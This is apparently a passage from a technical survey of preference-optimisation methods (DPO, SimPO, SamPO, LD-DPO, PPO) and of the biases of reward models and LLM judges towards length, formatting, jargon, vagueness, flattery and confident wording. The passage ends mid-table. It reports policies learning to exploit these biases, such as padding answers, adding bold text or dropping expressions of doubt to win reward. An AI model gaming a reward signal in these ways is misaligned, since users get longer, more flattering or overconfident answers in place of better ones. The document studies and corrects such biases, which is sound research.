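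A second comparison gives the opposite result. *Back to Basics* (2024) trained Llama-based models on HH with several methods. The DPO model's answers were the longest, averaging 104 tokens, and the PPO model's were the shortest, averaging 16. The PPO run looks unusually poor, because its answers were about a fifth as long as the average reply in HH and much less fluent, as measured by perplexity, than those from simpler reinforcement-learning algorithms such as RLOO. But DPO's answers were also longer than those of every other method, so the weak PPO run doesn't explain the whole result.

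The choice of data may also matter. HH mixes helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, so a reward model trained on it could favour short refusals to some prompts.

The most careful comparison of the two algorithms' performance doesn't settle the question either. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Tülu 2 13B with both algorithms on the same five labelled datasets. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average across their benchmarks and 3.4 points higher on length-controlled AlpacaEval, but they report no answer lengths. They used β = 0.01 and three epochs for DPO, and β = 0.05 and one epoch for PPO, because these settings worked well in pilot tests. That is reasonable for comparing performance, but it means any difference in length could come from the settings instead of the algorithms.

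Their results do show that PPO has the same trouble with prolonged training. In a three-epoch PPO run, the AlpacaEval score kept rising while scores for mathematics and for following explicit instructions eventually fell. PPO-trained models were also far more likely than DPO-trained ones to write out their reasoning on mathematical problems, so longer answers from PPO could be an improvement on those problems. A comparison of the two methods would therefore have to report length separately for different kinds of prompt.

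None of these experiments shows whether DPO or reinforcement learning lengthens answers more when both fit the same preferences equally well. They also vary both the loss function and the source of the training answers, since PPO uses answers generated during training and offline DPO uses answers collected beforehand. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) offers a way to separate these effects by varying how often DPO updates the model that generates its training answers, from never to after every step, and comparing the results with GRPO. If answers grew as much under fully online DPO as under GRPO, at the same distance from the reference model and with the same reward, the loss function would matter less for length than the source of the training answers.

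## Does the DPO loss itself depend on length?

Biased labels could account for much of the length that DPO adds to answers, but some researchers think the DPO loss would add length even without them. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, base this claim on the fact that the implicit reward is a sum over an answer's tokens:

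$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

DPO's implicit reward for an answer is a sum of log-ratios, one for each token. A longer answer has more terms, and this alone can make its reward larger. A separate reward model may also learn to favour length, but it gives the whole answer a single score instead of summing over tokens.

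### Why the sum can favour or punish length

Suppose that β is 0.1, that two equally good answers have 200 and 100 tokens, and that training has raised the log-probability of every token by 0.02. The rewards are

$$0.1\times 200\times 0.02 = 0.4 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.1\times 100\times 0.02 = 0.2$$

so the longer answer leads by 0.2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this means a 55% chance of winning. If training has instead lowered every log-probability by 0.02, the rewards are −0.4 and −0.2, and the longer answer trails by 0.2.

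This explains why papers on the subject seem to contradict each other. Lu and colleagues write that DPO overestimates the reward of a chosen answer that is much longer than the rejected one, which is true when the log-ratios are positive. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* states that the extra tokens of a longer answer lower its reward. Extra tokens always lower an answer's probability under both the trained model and the reference model, so the reward falls only if the log-ratios are negative.

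In practice, the average log-ratio can be negative or positive. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, measured the log-ratios of more than 55,000 tokens from a fixed set of answers. After DPO, the average was −0.30 per token for Mistral 7B and −0.16 for OLMo 7B. Negative averages are common because DPO often makes both answers in a pair less probable, an effect known as likelihood displacement. On the policy's own answers, however, the average log-ratio of a whole answer can't be negative, because it is a KL divergence. The same policy can therefore give long answers low rewards in one set and high rewards in another, which may help explain why Park and colleagues' results differed between the two sets.

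### From the reward to the update

Whether a high implicit reward trains the policy to write longer answers depends on how that reward affects the loss. DPO weights each pair's update in proportion to $\sigma(-z)$, where $z$ is the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's.

Lu and colleagues argue that overestimated rewards contribute more to the updates and so make the model verbose. But DPO gives a pair less weight the further the chosen answer's reward exceeds the rejected one's. With log-ratios of +0.02, the weight is 0.45 if the 200-token answer is the chosen one and 0.55 if it is the rejected one. So overestimating the reward of long answers makes DPO push towards them slightly less. With log-ratios of −0.02, the weights are reversed, and DPO pushes towards long answers slightly more.

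The effect could be much larger at the log-ratios that Im and colleagues measured. For Mistral 7B they used β = 0.03, so 100 extra tokens would lower an answer's reward by 0.89. If the tokens of both answers had the average log-ratio, the weight would be 0.71 when the longer answer is chosen and 0.29 when it is rejected. Updates towards longer answers would then be about 2.4 times as strong as updates away from them, even if judges chose longer and shorter answers equally often. This calculation is rough because chosen and rejected answers usually have different log-ratios. But it suggests that DPO could lengthen answers because summing the log-ratios makes the rewards of long answers too low, and the loss gives more weight to a pair when the chosen answer's reward is low compared with the rejected one's.

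The number of tokens also matters directly, because an update gives the same weight to every token in the pair. The 200-token answer therefore contributes twice as many terms as the 100-token one. As a result, training mostly raises probabilities when the longer answer is the chosen one and mostly lowers them when it is the rejected one.

*Length Desensitization* offers a more formal argument, based on how the loss changes with the probability of each answer:

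$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}\right| \Big/ \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right| = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}$$

The paper concludes that DPO favours longer chosen answers because a long answer is usually far less probable than a short one, which makes the loss far more sensitive to its probability. The formula is correct, but the imbalance disappears when the change is measured in log-probability. The derivatives for the chosen and rejected answers are then $-\beta\sigma(-z)$ and $+\beta\sigma(-z)$, which are equal in size whatever the lengths. The derivatives with respect to probability differ only because the same absolute change is a larger relative change for a less probable answer.

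With unlimited data and perfect training, the sum would cause no length bias. Two equally good answers would have the same total log-ratio, so if each token of the 100-token answer had gained 0.02, each token of the 200-token answer would have gained 0.01. The longer answer leads in the worked example only because the example assumes equal gains per token, which can happen in a partly trained policy. Since the optimum depends on total log-ratios, a loss that counts tokens differently may have a different optimum from the RLHF objective that DPO was derived from.

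### Four ways to count tokens

Researchers have proposed several such losses. SamPO uses an equal number of tokens from each answer, LD-DPO discounts the extra tokens of the longer answer, and length-normalised DPO uses the average log-ratio instead of the sum. The table applies them to the example with log-ratios of +0.02. If the log-ratios were −0.02, every reward would change sign.

| Loss | Reward of 200-token answer | Reward of 100-token answer | Lead of longer answer |
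|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (β = 0.1) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| LD-DPO (β = 0.1, extra tokens count half) | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| SamPO (β = 0.1) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Length-normalised DPO (β = 10) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

β has to be much larger in the last row because an average is much smaller than a sum. With answers of around 100 tokens, β = 10 has about the same effect as β = 0.1 in ordinary DPO.

### SamPO: equal numbers of tokens

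Lu and colleagues developed SamPO to remove the difference in token counts. If the two answers have $T_w$ and $T_l$ tokens, SamPO draws $T_m = \min(T_w, T_l)$ tokens at random from each and adds up only their log-ratios:

$$z_{\text{SamPO}} = \beta\sum_{t\in S_w}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,t})} - \beta\sum_{t\in S_l}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,t})}, \qquad |S_w|=|S_l|=T_m$$

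Here $S_w$ and $S_l$ are the sampled positions, and each probability still depends on the prompt and all the preceding tokens.

To test whether token counts mattered, the researchers used UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 pairs in which GPT-4 graded answers from various language models. They took one subset of 27,000 pairs in which the chosen answer was always longer and another in which it was always shorter. They trained Tülu 2 13B on each subset and on the full dataset. The table gives the average score on five benchmarks of mathematics, instruction following, common sense, knowledge and truthfulness. Before preference training, the model scored 49.7.

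| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Chosen answer shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| All pairs | 52.0 | 52.8 |

In the subset where the chosen answers were always shorter, ordinary DPO's score for following explicit instructions fell from 37.2 to 6.0, while SamPO's fell only to 33.9. Both methods used the same labels, so the nine-point difference in the average must come from how the losses count tokens. DPO may have done worse because it lowered the probabilities of many more tokens than it raised.

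The result for pairs with longer chosen answers fits SamPO's rationale less well. Lu and colleagues argue that overestimated rewards on these pairs make DPO verbose, but correcting the token counts barely changed the score. However, the benchmarks mostly test accuracy, so they could have missed a change in length.

SamPO usually produced shorter answers than DPO. Training Tülu 2 on all of UltraFeedback lengthened its AlpacaEval answers from 262 tokens to 372 with DPO and to 339 with SamPO. SamPO also had the higher length-controlled win rate (17.6% against 15.0%). Pythia 2.8B's answers on HH averaged 250 tokens after DPO and 113 after SamPO, and SamPO beat the SFT model more often than DPO did (83% against 74%). On TL;DR, however, SamPO's summaries were longer than DPO's (70 tokens against 54), and they also won more often (66% against 61%).

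Lu and colleagues also had a team of 30 mark answers from a 72-billion-parameter model as acceptable or incorrect. The team accepted 70.0% of answers before preference training, 72.0% after DPO and 78.2% after SamPO. This is useful support because it doesn't depend on an LLM judge, but a preference for longer answers among the team could still have influenced the results.

On average, SamPO's sampled sum equals an answer's mean log-ratio multiplied by the length of the shorter answer. SamPO is therefore close to averaging, with added randomness that may matter because a few tokens can dominate the sum. Im and colleagues found that 4.9% of the tokens accounted for about 68% of the total fall in log-probability for Mistral 7B, so two random halves of the same answer could have quite different rewards.

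Lu and colleagues consider sampling better than averaging because averaging smooths out the differences between tokens. They also tested a version that averages over tokens and multiplies the result by the mean length of the two answers. On Tülu 2, the averaged version gave answers of 283 tokens, considerably shorter than SamPO's, but its length-controlled win rate was only 14.5%. The two methods also differed in the scale of the reward, so the randomness of sampling may not explain SamPO's higher win rate.

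### LD-DPO: a discount on extra tokens

LD-DPO, the method introduced in *Length Desensitization*, keeps every token but gives less weight to those beyond the length of the shorter answer. If the shorter answer has $m$ tokens, LD-DPO replaces each answer's log-probability with

$$\log\hat\pi(y\mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{m}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) + \alpha\sum_{t=m+1}^{|y|}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

The second sum is empty for the shorter answer. Setting α to 1 gives ordinary DPO, while setting it to 0 ignores everything after token $m$.

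The discount assumes that extra length comes at the end. If a 200-token answer pads its opening and reaches its conclusion at token 180, LD-DPO counts the padding in full and discounts the conclusion. Setting α = 0, which ignores the extra tokens, therefore risks losing useful content, and it did not give the best results. The best values of α were 0.3 for Llama 2 13B Chat, 0.5 for Llama 3 8B Instruct and 0.6 for Qwen2 7B Instruct. The paper suggests that more capable models are less sensitive to length, but three models are too few to establish this.

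One ablation with Llama 3 8B Instruct applied the discount to only the chosen or only the rejected answer in each pair. The trained model's answers averaged 393 tokens after DPO without the discount, 352 with the discount on chosen answers only, 351 on rejected answers only, and 308 on both.

The third figure is surprising because discounting the extra tokens of a long rejected answer weakens the push against them, which might be expected to make the policy's answers longer. The paper's explanation is that the discount shifts training towards the shorter chosen answer. Without the discount, DPO can learn to rank such a pair correctly by lowering the probability of the rejected answer's many tokens, without learning much from the chosen one. So the sum's effect on length is more complicated than a bonus for every extra token.

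### Length-normalised DPO: the average log-ratio

Averaging is an older idea than either method. In their survey of DPO, Liu and colleagues describe two early methods, RRHF and preference ranking optimisation, that compare answers by their average log-probability per token. Length-normalised DPO does the same with log-ratios:

$$\hat r_{\text{avg}}(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

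This looks neutral towards length, but it changes the optimum. If the averaged rewards fit the true rewards $r$ perfectly, the policy must satisfy

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{|y|\,\big(r(x,y)-c(x)\big)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $c(x)$ is a threshold that makes the probabilities add up to one. In ordinary DPO, two equally good answers gain the same factor. Here the exponent is multiplied by length, so a long answer above the threshold gains more than a short one, and a long answer below it loses more.

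With β = 10, a reward 0.1 above the threshold multiplies the probability of a 100-token answer by 2.7 and that of a 200-token answer by 7.4. A reward 0.1 below the threshold multiplies these probabilities by 0.37 and 0.14. Averaging removes the length dependence from the training reward but can make the policy favour longer answers among good ones and shorter answers among poor ones.

Im and colleagues list REFA, another direct method, among the works that try to stop models from exploiting length normalisation. The REFA paper argues that averaging creates a new shortcut, in which the model cuts poor answers short. This is consistent with the formula, under which the shortest of several equally poor answers loses the least probability. Ending a bad answer early may be better for the user, but it can also replace an attempt at a hard question with something too brief to help.

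As in GRPO, dividing by length also weakens the training signal on each token of a long answer, whether the answer is chosen or rejected. These effects can partly cancel, so the overall effect on length is hard to predict from the formula.

### Tests of averaging in 2026

*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) tests length normalisation in AttentionPO, a variant of DPO. AttentionPO asks the model which of two answers is better and gives more weight to the tokens that the model attends to when it decides. The weights in each answer add up to one, and AttentionPO multiplies them by the number of tokens in the answer so that the total weight is the same as in ordinary DPO. The length-normalised version leaves out this multiplication.

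The researchers trained both versions from Llama 3 8B Instruct and tested them on AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. In MT-Bench, an LLM judge scores answers to 80 questions on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Version | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not normalised | 60.8% | 58.3% | 7.19 | 52.1% |
| Length-normalised | 62.0% | 55.7% | 6.79 | 44.6% |

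Normalisation lowered every score except the length-controlled one. If it also made answers shorter, the judge's preference for length could explain part of the fall. But the Arena-Hard score fell a lot, and the normalised version also scored well below ordinary DPO there (54.0%).

A poor choice of β is an unlikely explanation. The researchers raised β from 0.005 to 2.0 for the normalised version, and the two settings are roughly equivalent because the training answers averaged about 360 tokens. The data may matter more, since the chosen answers averaged 357 tokens and the rejected ones 366, which left no overall bias towards longer answers for normalisation to correct.

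Huang and colleagues suspect that the problem is a mismatch with the original RL objective, because the normalised version maximises average reward per token instead of total reward. This explanation is closely related to the changed optimum above, but the experiment doesn't test it directly.

Im and colleagues found that length-normalised DPO works better with a penalty for changing the combined probability of the two answers, also measured per token. Removing the penalty from their method, N-DPO, lowered the length-controlled win rate by 1.9 points for Mistral 7B, 0.9 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.7 for OLMo 7B. In the main comparison, N-DPO beat ordinary DPO by 0.9 to 3.3 points, so the penalty could account for a good part of its advantage.

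### Why one developer still averages

Some developers still prefer the averaged loss, especially for models that write long solutions. In *Limite 1B*, Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) used it to train a one-billion-parameter mathematics model, after distillation from a larger model and before reinforcement learning. They set β to 5 and trained for 140 updates of 128 pairs each. Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answers, and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones.

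The stated reason for averaging is that a summed reward grows with the number of tokens, so when two answers differ in length, part of the difference in their rewards has nothing to do with quality. Averaging is meant to stop training from favouring either shorter or longer answers. The concern is greater for reasoning models, whose solutions can differ by thousands of tokens. With β = 0.1 and a log-ratio of 0.02 per token, 1,000 extra tokens add 2 to the reward, which by itself gives a predicted win rate of 88%.

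Prignano and colleagues did not compare the averaged loss with ordinary DPO. After this stage, with a limit of 64,000 tokens, accuracy rose on three mathematics benchmarks and fell on four.

Solutions also seem to have become longer after DPO. Doubling the token limit raised accuracy on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, by 2.5 points before DPO and by 6.8 points after it. The larger gain could mean that more solutions were reaching the lower limit, but the tests at the two limits also differed in how many requests the system handled at once.

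### SimPO: averaging without a reference model

SimPO uses the policy's average log-probability and drops the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

The target margin γ requires the chosen answer to score higher than the rejected one by a set amount. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the term in brackets reaches zero only when the chosen answer's average log-probability is 0.5 higher than the rejected answer's, which means its tokens are about 65% more probable by geometric mean.

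A comparison between SimPO and DPO can't isolate the effect of averaging, because SimPO also drops the reference model, which changes more than the treatment of length. In DPO, every answer starts with an implicit reward of zero, whereas in SimPO an answer with predictable wording starts with a higher reward than a better answer with unusual wording. SimPO's loss also has no reference probability for measuring how far the policy has moved.

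In the HH experiment by Lu and colleagues, SimPO's replies averaged 15 tokens. For a prompt where the dataset's preferred reply promised to provide some links, SimPO's reply was "Sure!". GPT-4 still judged SimPO's replies better than the SFT model's 79% of the time, so the problem did not show in the win rate. On TL;DR, SimPO's summaries averaged 32 tokens and sometimes lacked a subject, and their win rate was 33%. These results fit the concern raised in REFA about cutting answers short, although the missing reference model or unsuitable settings may also have contributed.

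SimPO has done much better elsewhere. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval from four papers. The judges and settings differ between papers, so only the two scores within a row are comparable.

| Source | Starting model | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Tülu 2 13B | 15.0% | 7.8% |
| Lu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 23.2% | 31.3% |
| *Length Desensitization* | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.2% | 39.1% |
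| Huang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 49.0% | 56.8% |
| Huang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, after SFT | 22.9% | 32.3% |
| Im and colleagues | Mistral 7B Instruct | 23.7% | 26.3% |
| Im and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 21.7% | 26.7% |
| Im and colleagues | OLMo 7B, after SFT | 9.0% | 5.2% |

SimPO's advantage over DPO ranged from −1 to +8 points even with the same starting model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. Differences in tuning are one likely reason. Huang and colleagues used settings that SimPO's developers had searched for separately, while *Length Desensitization* reports a single setting for all six of its starting models.

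Training that raises the win rate can also weaken other abilities. On Tülu 2, SimPO lowered accuracy in school mathematics from 40.6% to 29.6%. SimPO's developers also released a version of Llama 3 that they had trained on different data. In tests by Lu and colleagues, it had a length-controlled win rate of 43.4%, but its average on the five other benchmarks was slightly lower than before preference training.

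### How much length does the sum add?

If the token sum were the main reason DPO lengthens answers, losses without it should prevent most of the increase in length. *Length Desensitization* trained six starting models on UltraFeedback with each loss in the table. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval and, in brackets, average answer lengths in tokens.

| Starting model | Before | DPO | SimPO | SamPO | LD-DPO |
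|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, after SFT | 6.6% (220) | 6.7% (266) | 7.3% (246) | 8.8% (259) | 10.4% (208) |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 23.5% (452) | 25.5% (487) | 26.4% (471) | 26.1% (484) | 28.2% (449) |
| Llama 3 8B, after SFT | 8.4% (167) | 12.6% (235) | 10.0% (194) | 14.6% (200) | 16.8% (144) |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 38.3% (326) | 40.2% (393) | 39.1% (374) | 40.8% (368) | 44.0% (308) |
| Qwen2 7B, after SFT | 7.6% (173) | 10.2% (204) | 12.1% (181) | 10.9% (187) | 12.1% (155) |
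| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 34.1% (373) | 35.6% (437) | 35.1% (430) | 37.1% (399) | 40.9% (356) |

SimPO and SamPO both made answers longer than the starting model's in all six cases. On average, SamPO added 62% as much length as DPO, and SimPO added 56%. If this remaining increase comes from the labels, the token sum would account for around 40% of the length DPO added. Attributing the rest to the labels is plausible for UltraFeedback, where the average chosen answer is 14% longer than the average rejected one, based on Huang and colleagues' figures.

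The estimate is very rough because the share that remained varied from 41% to 91% for SamPO and from 26% to 89% for SimPO, and the methods may have moved the policies different distances from their starting points. The growth also depends on the set-up. DPO lengthened the answers of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 326 to 393 tokens here, but Lu and colleagues found almost no change (421 to 422) with the same starting model and dataset.

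LD-DPO made answers shorter than the starting model's in every case, even though the labels favoured longer ones on average. So it seems to do more than stop DPO from exaggerating the labels' preference for length. It also had the highest length-controlled win rate for all six models, but it had an advantage in tuning, because the paper tried ten values of α for LD-DPO and lists only one setting each for SamPO and SimPO.

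## Which other surface features do preference models reward?

Preference models, meaning both reward models and LLM judges, also tend to favour lists, bold text, technical language, vague claims and confident wording. These features are harder to study than length, because two answers that differ in one of them usually differ in many other ways. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore tested preference models on answers rewritten to differ mainly in one feature.

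### Pairs that differ in one feature

For each question, GPT-4o wrote an answer, rewrote it to add the feature, then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions, so any side effects of rewriting should appear in both. They made 100 pairs for each of five features: length, structure (mostly lists), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. In one jargon pair, "helps maintain healthy blood pressure" becomes "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". In one vagueness pair, the specific answer explains that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers the risk of diabetes, while the vague one says it "helps with weight" and "supports health".

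Four reward models and three LLM judges chose between the two versions, and three people voted on each pair. A model's skew is the share of pairs in which it picks the version with more of the feature. Its miscalibration is the share of pairs in which its pick differs from the majority vote. A model can have the same skew as the voters and still be highly miscalibrated. If the model and the voters each pick the jargon version in half of the pairs, but never in the same pairs, the miscalibration is 100%.

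The reward models chose the version with jargon in 47.5% of pairs, while people chose it in 20.9%. The reward models mildly favoured padded responses, choosing them in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose them in 33.7%. The reward models also chose the vague version about 61% of the time, and their choices differed from people's on more than half of the vagueness pairs. They most strongly preferred structure (89.5%), but people liked lists about as much, and the choices differed on only 12.6% of those pairs. Across the five features, the reward models' choices differed from people's in 39.4% of cases.

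For jargon, the reward models matched people's choices no better than chance. They disagreed with people on slightly more than 50% of the pairs. Given how often each chose the response with more jargon, they would have disagreed on 49% if their choices had been unrelated. So there was no sign that the reward models distinguished questions that suit technical language from those where it gets in the way.

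Some of the disagreement on other features is probably due to noise in the human votes. The paper's measure of agreement for a pair is 1 if all three people agree and two thirds if only two do. People choosing at random would average between 71% and 75%, depending on how often they declared a tie. Agreement was 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy, so the majority vote on a single pair is weak evidence of which answer is better. The overall skews are more reliable because they average over many pairs. Agreement was highest for vagueness (85.7%), but the three voters for that feature were the researchers themselves.

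Structure may also contribute to the vagueness result. In the paper's example, the vague answer groups its points under eight labels, such as "Data Utilization" and "Ongoing Challenges", while the specific answer is in ordinary prose. A reward model that gives lists higher scores could score the vague answer higher for that reason alone.

The LLM judges disagreed with people most on length and vagueness. They also chose the flattering version in roughly 75% to 85% of the sycophancy pairs, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models chose it less often than people did.

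### From training labels to reward models

On average, each feature's correlation with the choices was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people. To find out where the difference came from, the researchers examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the Skywork collection, the preference data behind all four reward models. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time.

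Training can greatly amplify small imbalances like these. Suppose jargon alone accounts for the 54.4%. Under the Bradley–Terry model and with β = 0.1, the optimal policy would use the jargon version 85% of the time when the reference model had no preference between the two. The 65.5% for structure would multiply the odds of a structured answer by about 600. These figures are only illustrations, since the chosen answers were probably also better in other ways.

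The training labels explain the reward models' preference for some features better than others. For length, vagueness and sycophancy, the correlation with human choices was about the same in the training data as in the rewritten pairs, where people mostly rejected padding. So a simple preference for length in the labels does not seem to explain why the models favor padded answers. They may have learned to favor length because it often accompanies another feature in ordinary answers, such as the number of facts, and then kept favoring it when that feature was missing.

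To reduce these biases, the researchers fine-tuned the reward models on counterfactual examples. They took pairs of answers without the unwanted feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and kept the chosen answer as the winner. With 500 to 1,000 such examples per feature, average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

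Most of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon, where miscalibration fell by 23 and 17 points. It fell by 3 points for length, well within the margin of error, and rose by about 4 or 5 points for structure and sycophancy. The method can overcorrect because the feature always appears in the losing answer, which trains a reward model to penalise it even when people are indifferent to it or like it. The training examples also came from the same kind of GPT-4o rewriting as the test pairs, so the reward models may have learned to detect GPT-4o's way of adding jargon.

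Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a policy with any of these reward models. A policy can learn to use jargon or vague claims only if some of its answers already contain them and no easier feature earns the same reward. Format is a better test of whether a policy learns a reward model's biases, because a program can count the lists and bold text in the policy's answers.

### Lists and bold text

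*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) took answers that contained a format such as bold text, removed only that format, and had preference models compare the two versions, using 200 pairs per format. An unbiased model should pick the formatted version about half the time.

| Preference model | Bold | Emoji | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (LLM judge) | 89.5% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
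| FsfairX (reward model) | 95.5% | 15.0% | 64.5% |
| ArmoRM (reward model) | 98.0% | 55.0% | 27.0% |
| Zephyr (implicit reward after DPO) | 37.5% | 26.5% | 58.0% |

Bold text was the most widely favoured format, although it might make some answers easier to read. It could also reverse a judgement about content. In one example, GPT-4 compared two solutions to a problem about the length of a building's shadow. It preferred the one with more rigorous notation, but switched to the other once bold headings were added to it.

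Zephyr's implicit reward mostly disfavoured bold text and emojis, which shows that a DPO-trained model need not share the format biases of reward models. A likely reason is that its training data came from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 graded helpfulness, honesty and other qualities separately, and where chosen and rejected answers differed less in format than in the other datasets Zhang and colleagues examined.

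They then tested how few biased labels it takes to bias a reward model. They removed every pair with bold text or lists from a version of UltraFeedback and trained a reward model on the rest. It picked the bold version 57.5% of the time and the list version 51.0%. When they added pairs in which the formatted answer always won, as 0.7% of the data, these figures rose to 88.0% for bold and 77.5% for lists. The effect is so large partly because the rest of the data contained no examples of a formatted answer losing. Ordinary datasets include many, so reward models trained on them should be harder to bias.

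The researchers next used a reward model biased towards both formats to train policies. All started from the same SFT version of Llama 3 8B and used the same 60,000 prompts. For offline DPO, the starting model generated five answers to each prompt, and the answers that the reward model scored highest and lowest formed a pair. For iterative DPO, the researchers divided the prompts into three rounds, with new answers and a new reference model in each.

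| Training | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |

All three methods increased both formats, and iterative DPO, which uses no reinforcement learning, produced the most formatting. Sampling new answers during training seems to have mattered more than the choice between PPO and DPO. Offline DPO could reinforce bold text only in the few existing answers that had it, whereas PPO and iterative DPO kept sampling from policies that used it more and more. After one round on 20,000 prompts, iterative DPO produced about as much formatting as offline DPO did after training on all 60,000.

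The comparison does not rank the algorithms themselves. PPO used a KL coefficient of 0.01 and DPO used β = 0.1. Iterative DPO could drift further because its reference model changed after each round. The reward model also affects the result. Two earlier projects had trained the same SFT model with different reward models. An iterative DPO model used bold text in 41.5% of answers and lists in 48.7%, while a PPO model used bold text in 7.9% and lists in 57.4%.

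The win rates in the table are also hard to interpret because they control for length but not for format. GPT-4 judges tend to favor bold text, so formatting may explain part of iterative DPO's lead.

Best-of-N sampling had a smaller effect. When the same biased reward model selected among answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which already formats heavily, the share with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. Selection can only choose among answers the model already writes, so it cannot change their style as much as training can. The share with lists also rose under the reward model that had shown no preference for lists (51.0%) in the controlled pairs. Some of that increase may be harmless if the better answers also happened to contain lists.

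Removing formatted pairs from the training data discarded 57% of the pairs and lowered the reward model's accuracy on all four parts of RewardBench. Zhang and colleagues had more success with a reward model that gives two scores, one for content and one for format. The two scores are trained together to fit the labels, while an extra loss keeps the content score from correlating with the amount of formatting. The content score was higher for bold answers 50.5% of the time and for list answers 53.0%, down from 89.0% and 92.5%, with little or no loss of accuracy. They used it to rank existing models but did not train a policy with it.

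### The penalty for hedging

Preference models can also rank an answer lower because it expresses uncertainty. *One Bias After Another* tested this on five reward models, four of them recent, using multiple-choice questions on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The researchers added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers and compared the scores. A good reward model may score a hedged correct answer slightly below a plain one, but it should score both above any wrong answer. Among wrong answers, it should score hedged ones higher.

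Hedging the correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points (range 9.4 to 30.6). Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a recent model that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, preferred a hedged correct answer to an unhedged wrong one on only 26.5% of the mathematics questions and 46.3% of the MMLU questions. When both answers were wrong, it almost never preferred the hedged one.

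The penalty also barely depended on whether the reward model could answer the question. On MMLU, the model preferred the plain form of the correct answer 99.7% of the time when it could and 98.6% when it could not. A policy trained with such a reward would have almost no incentive to hedge only when it is likely to be wrong.

The bias seems to be against doubt rather than in favour of certainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with expressions of certainty 0.82, and statements with expressions of doubt −1.86. Human annotators were also biased against expressions of doubt, and expressions of certainty were slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%). After RLHF, models used more expressions of certainty than of doubt, the reverse of base models and models with only instruction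 tuning. If training mainly removes expressions of doubt, that could explain this reversal even though the labels don't favour certainty.

### Does overconfidence reach the policy?

A model can also state its confidence as a number. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether preference models reward high numbers. They gave one copy of an answer a random confidence score from 7 to 10 and another copy a random score from 0 to 3. Both ArmoRM and the implicit reward of Tülu 2 7B, a DPO-trained model, consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, even for rejected answers. The preference was weaker when the prompt did not ask for a confidence score.

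They then asked models, before and after preference training, to answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. Their main measure was calibration error, which they computed by grouping answers by stated confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps. The table shows their results averaged over six question sets, for answers without written reasoning. The last column is the sum of accuracy and calibration error, which equals the model's average stated confidence if it is overconfident in every group, and is an upper limit on it otherwise.

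| Starting model | Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Estimated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | None (SFT model) | 55.2% | 39.6 points | 94.7% |
| | PPO | 55.7% | 40.1 points | 95.8% |
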